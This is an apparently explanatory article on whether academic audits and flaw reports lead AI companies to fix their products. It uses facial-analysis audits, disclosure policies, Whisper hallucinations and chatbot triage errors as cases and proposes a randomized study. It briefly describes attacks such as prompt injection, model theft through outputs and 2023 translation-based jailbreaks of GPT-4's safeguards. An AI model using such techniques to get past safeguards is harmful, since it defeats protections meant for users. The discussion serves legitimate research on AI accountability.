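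Together, the three studies come close to a natural experiment in which companies improved in the order that researchers named them. The photos changed between rounds, so Amazon's fall from 31.4 to 0.5 points is inexact. Celebrities may also be easier for these companies' software, since all three sold tools for recognizing them, but Clarifai had the same advantage and still did badly.

The improvement did not extend to every task. When estimating age instead of sex, Microsoft's and Amazon's software both had gaps of about 29 points and again did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that researchers have publicly tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found large racial differences in 2019 when it tested 189 algorithms on another task, checking whether two photos show the same person.

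### Why chatbots may be harder to fix

These products label the person in a photo as male or female, so anyone can count the mistakes. The companies' statements suggest that they fixed the problem largely by training on more varied photos, which also made the products more accurate overall and so gave the companies a commercial reason to do it.

A chatbot's failures are more varied, and fixing one can create another. If a company makes its chatbot send more asthma patients to the emergency department, the chatbot will probably also send some who could have stayed at home. The company may have to weigh those unnecessary visits before accepting that an academic has found a flaw.

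Publicity may also work differently for chatbot studies. Gender Shades compared three companies on one simple question, and the *New York Times* covered the result. That put pressure on each company to keep up with the other two. A finding about one chatbot's advice on one illness competes with many others for attention, and it may put no pressure on rivals that the study didn't test.

### Whether companies accept the report

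The Gender Shades researchers sent their paper directly to the companies. Many AI companies also have formal reporting channels, but these are often meant for ordinary security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws. Among developers of general-purpose models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no channel.

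Companies whose policies mention problems such as one customer seeing another's data almost always accept reports of them. Policies that mention the failures academics often study are much less likely to allow reports:

| Type of failure | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
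| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

In Piao and colleagues' sample, 5 percent of companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet those subjects made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents that the researchers linked to companies in the sample. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the 41 percent figure, but the mismatch is large.

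Companies gave practical reasons for excluding these reports. OpenAI wrote in its policy that problems with a model's behavior "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google wrote in its own that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. That difficulty is a better reason for not promising a fix than for turning away the report. Both companies did offer other ways to report such problems, and OpenAI has since opened its bounty to some safety failures.

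Companies' policies on accepting reports of attacks have often lagged behind research. Academics published the first attack that copied a model through its answers in 2016, but no company explicitly said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it. Researchers had studied a related attack by 2019, and the software company Asana invited reports of prompt injection in 2020.

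These dates show when companies changed their written policies, and a company may have accepted reports earlier. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI flaws even though its policy does not mention them. Piao and colleagues did not count how many reports companies received or accepted, so their study is better evidence of whether a tester can expect a company to consider a report than of what happens afterwards.

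Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that their language software shared the same flaw. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

### What companies fixed, and what came back

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, is one of the few AI products that academics have tested before and after a change. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips from recorded interviews through it in the spring of 2023. In 187 of them, Whisper added words nobody had spoken, sometimes describing violence or illnesses. When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

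Chance alone cannot explain such a large drop in failures. Some of the clips had failed by chance and would tend to do better on a rerun, but 125 of the 187 had failed in both spring runs. Koenecke and colleagues also reran 250 randomly chosen clips and found only one new hallucination. They think an update that OpenAI released in late November probably caused the drop.

This case is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem but very weak evidence that academics caused the fix. OpenAI released that update more than six months before the researchers presented their paper in June 2024, so publication can't have prompted it. OpenAI may have heard about the problem from users, or it may have been trying to match its competitors. Five other companies' speech services, including Google's and Amazon's, produced no comparable invented text when the researchers gave them the same 187 clips.

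Whisper can still produce text from recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the downloadable large-v3 version did so for 40.3 percent of such recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested three of OpenAI's downloadable versions on 1,810 clips of room noise, music and other sounds. All three produced text for every clip, though sometimes only a period. Large-v3 produced words for 61.9 percent of the 42 room-noise clips, and the older large-v2 did for 85.7 percent.

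These tests don't show that OpenAI's 2023 fix failed. Koenecke and colleagues used the company's API and recordings of people talking, while Zolkepli ran the models directly on clips with no speech. To find out whether the original failure returned, researchers would have to run the 187 interview clips through the current API.

Zolkepli's results also show that a fix can look better than it is if it is retested only on clips without speech. A version of Whisper retrained by the Malaysian group Mesolitica wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the room-noise clips. But on clips with speech, it correctly transcribed only 41.1 percent of the phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for OpenAI's original.

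Zolkepli then trained a version of Whisper on clips without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. This version wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and correctly transcribed 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. Outsiders could make this repair because Whisper is an open-weight model. But OpenAI can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Large-v3 alone gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, and other developers use Whisper's transcripts to train new models, which can inherit the flaw.

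GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, improved less. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated an earlier study and found security weaknesses in 27 percent of suggestions, down from 36 percent. Six of the 28 scenarios improved by more than half, but the rating of Copilot's top suggestion stayed the same in 16. Stricter removal of duplicate suggestions could explain part of the overall drop. The comparison also can't show whether GitHub was responding to the earlier study.

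It is harder still to tell whether OpenAI fixed the failures in ChatGPT Health. In June 2026, four months after Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results, OpenAI announced better health answers in its free chatbot. Southern (2026) writes in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that the new default model performed about as well as the company's most advanced models on OpenAI's own health tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged only 7 of 150 respiratory cases. But both results come from products other than ChatGPT Health, tested on different questions. Running the original prompts through the current version of ChatGPT Health would test whether the asthma failure has been fixed.

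In 2023, simply translating harmful requests into less widely spoken languages got past GPT-4's safeguards. This now rarely works on commercial models, but the improvement could have come from broader multilingual training rather than outside testing.

It is easier to tell whether a report led to a change when the company invited the report. OpenAI, for example, changed its gpt-oss experiments in response to outside assessors. But OpenAI had chosen those assessors, and they improved a safety test rather than the model itself.

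### Lessons from software security

Researchers have much better records of what happens to reports of ordinary software flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that send outside maintainers a small number of carefully checked reports with programs that send reports in bulk.

| Source of the reports | Type | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI security agent | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
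| Project Zero, Google's team of human experts | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| XBOW, an AI security company | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Careful reports may get better results, since a maintainer with 3,000 unsorted reports may not have time to read them all. However, Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs also differ in the software they examined, how serious and valid the flaws were, and how long maintainers had to fix them. The two Anthropic rows are a closer comparison because the reports came from the same company, but the flaws it reviewed may have been of a different kind.

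Bulk reports can lead to more fixes when they arrive as part of the maintainers' normal work. OSS-Fuzz, an automated service that tests open-source software, reported nearly 24,000 flaws, and maintainers fixed 71 percent of them within 90 days. An AI company could add academics' test cases to the checks it runs before every release, which would also help it notice if an old failure returned.

Deadlines may also affect how quickly companies fix flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software companies, gives them 120 days to respond. Among its cases that ended in a fix, the median time to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so many companies evidently use most of the time they get. Academics who set no publication date may therefore wait longer for a fix. Google's Chrome team was much faster, however, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

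These figures may be too optimistic for chatbots. A software flaw usually has a specific cause that a programmer can remove, though one study found that about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete. Retraining a model, by contrast, may reduce a failure without eliminating it. But a company that runs its own chatbot can deliver a fix to every user at once, while businesses can take more than six months to install a software update on 90 percent of their machines.

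### Other reasons models improve

Newer models make fewer mistakes even when nobody has reported those mistakes. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding failures, reports an average error rate of 75 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-5.2. The number of distinct groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. OpenAI had already released both models, so it could not have been responding to this study. Any academic who finds a flaw in one model and retests its successor will probably see some improvement, whether or not the company read the report.

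Companies also respond to lawsuits. When researchers showed that commercial models could reproduce long passages from books, publishers and authors were already suing AI companies over copyright. A company that later strengthened its protection against copying could have been acting on the research, its lawyers' advice or both.

News coverage is more complicated because it can be part of how an academic study leads to change. A university's audit deserves some of the credit if a newspaper reports on it and the company then fixes the product, but not if reporters discover the problem themselves. Gender Shades can't separate the effect of its findings from the effect of publicity, since the researchers used a website and a video to draw attention to them.

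A company could at least separate the effect of its own fix from that of a general model upgrade. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a developer recreated five past failures of AI coding agents and ran them with and without the fixes. The developer repeated two of them on older models, with three runs for each combination. If a new model still fails without the fix, the fix is still useful; otherwise, the upgrade has made it unnecessary for that problem.

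Three runs are far too few to measure a rare failure, but a company could easily do thousands. Academics usually can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they can't remove its safeguards or bring back an old version.

### From fewer failures to less harm

A lower failure rate may not reduce harm by the same amount, because better advice helps only the people who follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53 percent of patients who were told they needed emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may have gone later or turned out not to need emergency care.

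In the review, under-triage rates ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent, and no study reported a serious injury or death caused by AI triage. This is mildly reassuring, but such events could be too rare for these studies to detect. One study covered only 126 assessments, so even if none of those patients had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4 percent by the rule of three. To show that fixing a chatbot had saved lives, a study would need to follow up many more patients.

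Better performance can also make a harmful use easier. Raji and colleagues point out that software for guessing people's sex can hurt transgender and non-binary people whether its answer is right or wrong. Police can use more accurate face recognition to watch more people. Removing the product may do more to prevent those harms than improving it.

In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law was in place. *Two-Face* (2021) counts IBM's decision among the benefits of audits like Gender Shades. But the companies acted during nationwide protests against racism and police violence, more than two years after Gender Shades appeared. The audits probably strengthened the protesters' case, but it seems unlikely that the companies would have acted without the protests.

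### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could measure how much a report matters by choosing at random which flaws to report first. They would need many confirmed flaws, which several university labs could pool:

1. The labs choose 84 flaws in current chatbots and sort them into 42 pairs. Both flaws in a pair affect the same company's product and have similar severity and failure rates.
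2. For each pair, a coin toss decides which flaw the labs report immediately. They hold the other for six months.
3. A separate team retests every flaw each month without knowing which ones the labs have reported. It uses the original prompts and reworded versions, from accounts that the company can't connect to the study.
4. The team counts a flaw as fixed if its failure rate falls by at least 80 percent and stays down for three months. It also checks whether the fix caused new problems, such as refusing harmless questions.

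Suppose that after six months the companies have fixed 25 of the 42 flaws that the labs reported and 13 of the 42 that the labs held back. Lawsuits, news stories and better training would affect both groups about equally, so roughly 13 of the reported flaws would have been fixed anyway. The reports would account for the other 12, a difference of 29 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 49.

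The reworded prompts matter because a company might fix only the exact examples in the report. The two flaws in a pair also shouldn't be too similar. If the reported flaw was bad advice about asthma and the unreported one was bad advice about another lung disease, retraining the chatbot might fix both, and the study would underestimate the benefit of the report. To measure the effect of publicity, the labs could add a third group of flaws that they both report and publish at once.

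The main objection to this design is that it leaves some users exposed to known flaws for an extra six months. An ethics committee could reasonably allow that for flaws such as invented book titles, but not for missed medical emergencies or help with weapons. For dangerous flaws, researchers would have to report everything immediately and randomize something else. For example, they could include a ready-made set of test cases in a random half of their reports to companies, to see whether that leads to faster and more lasting fixes.
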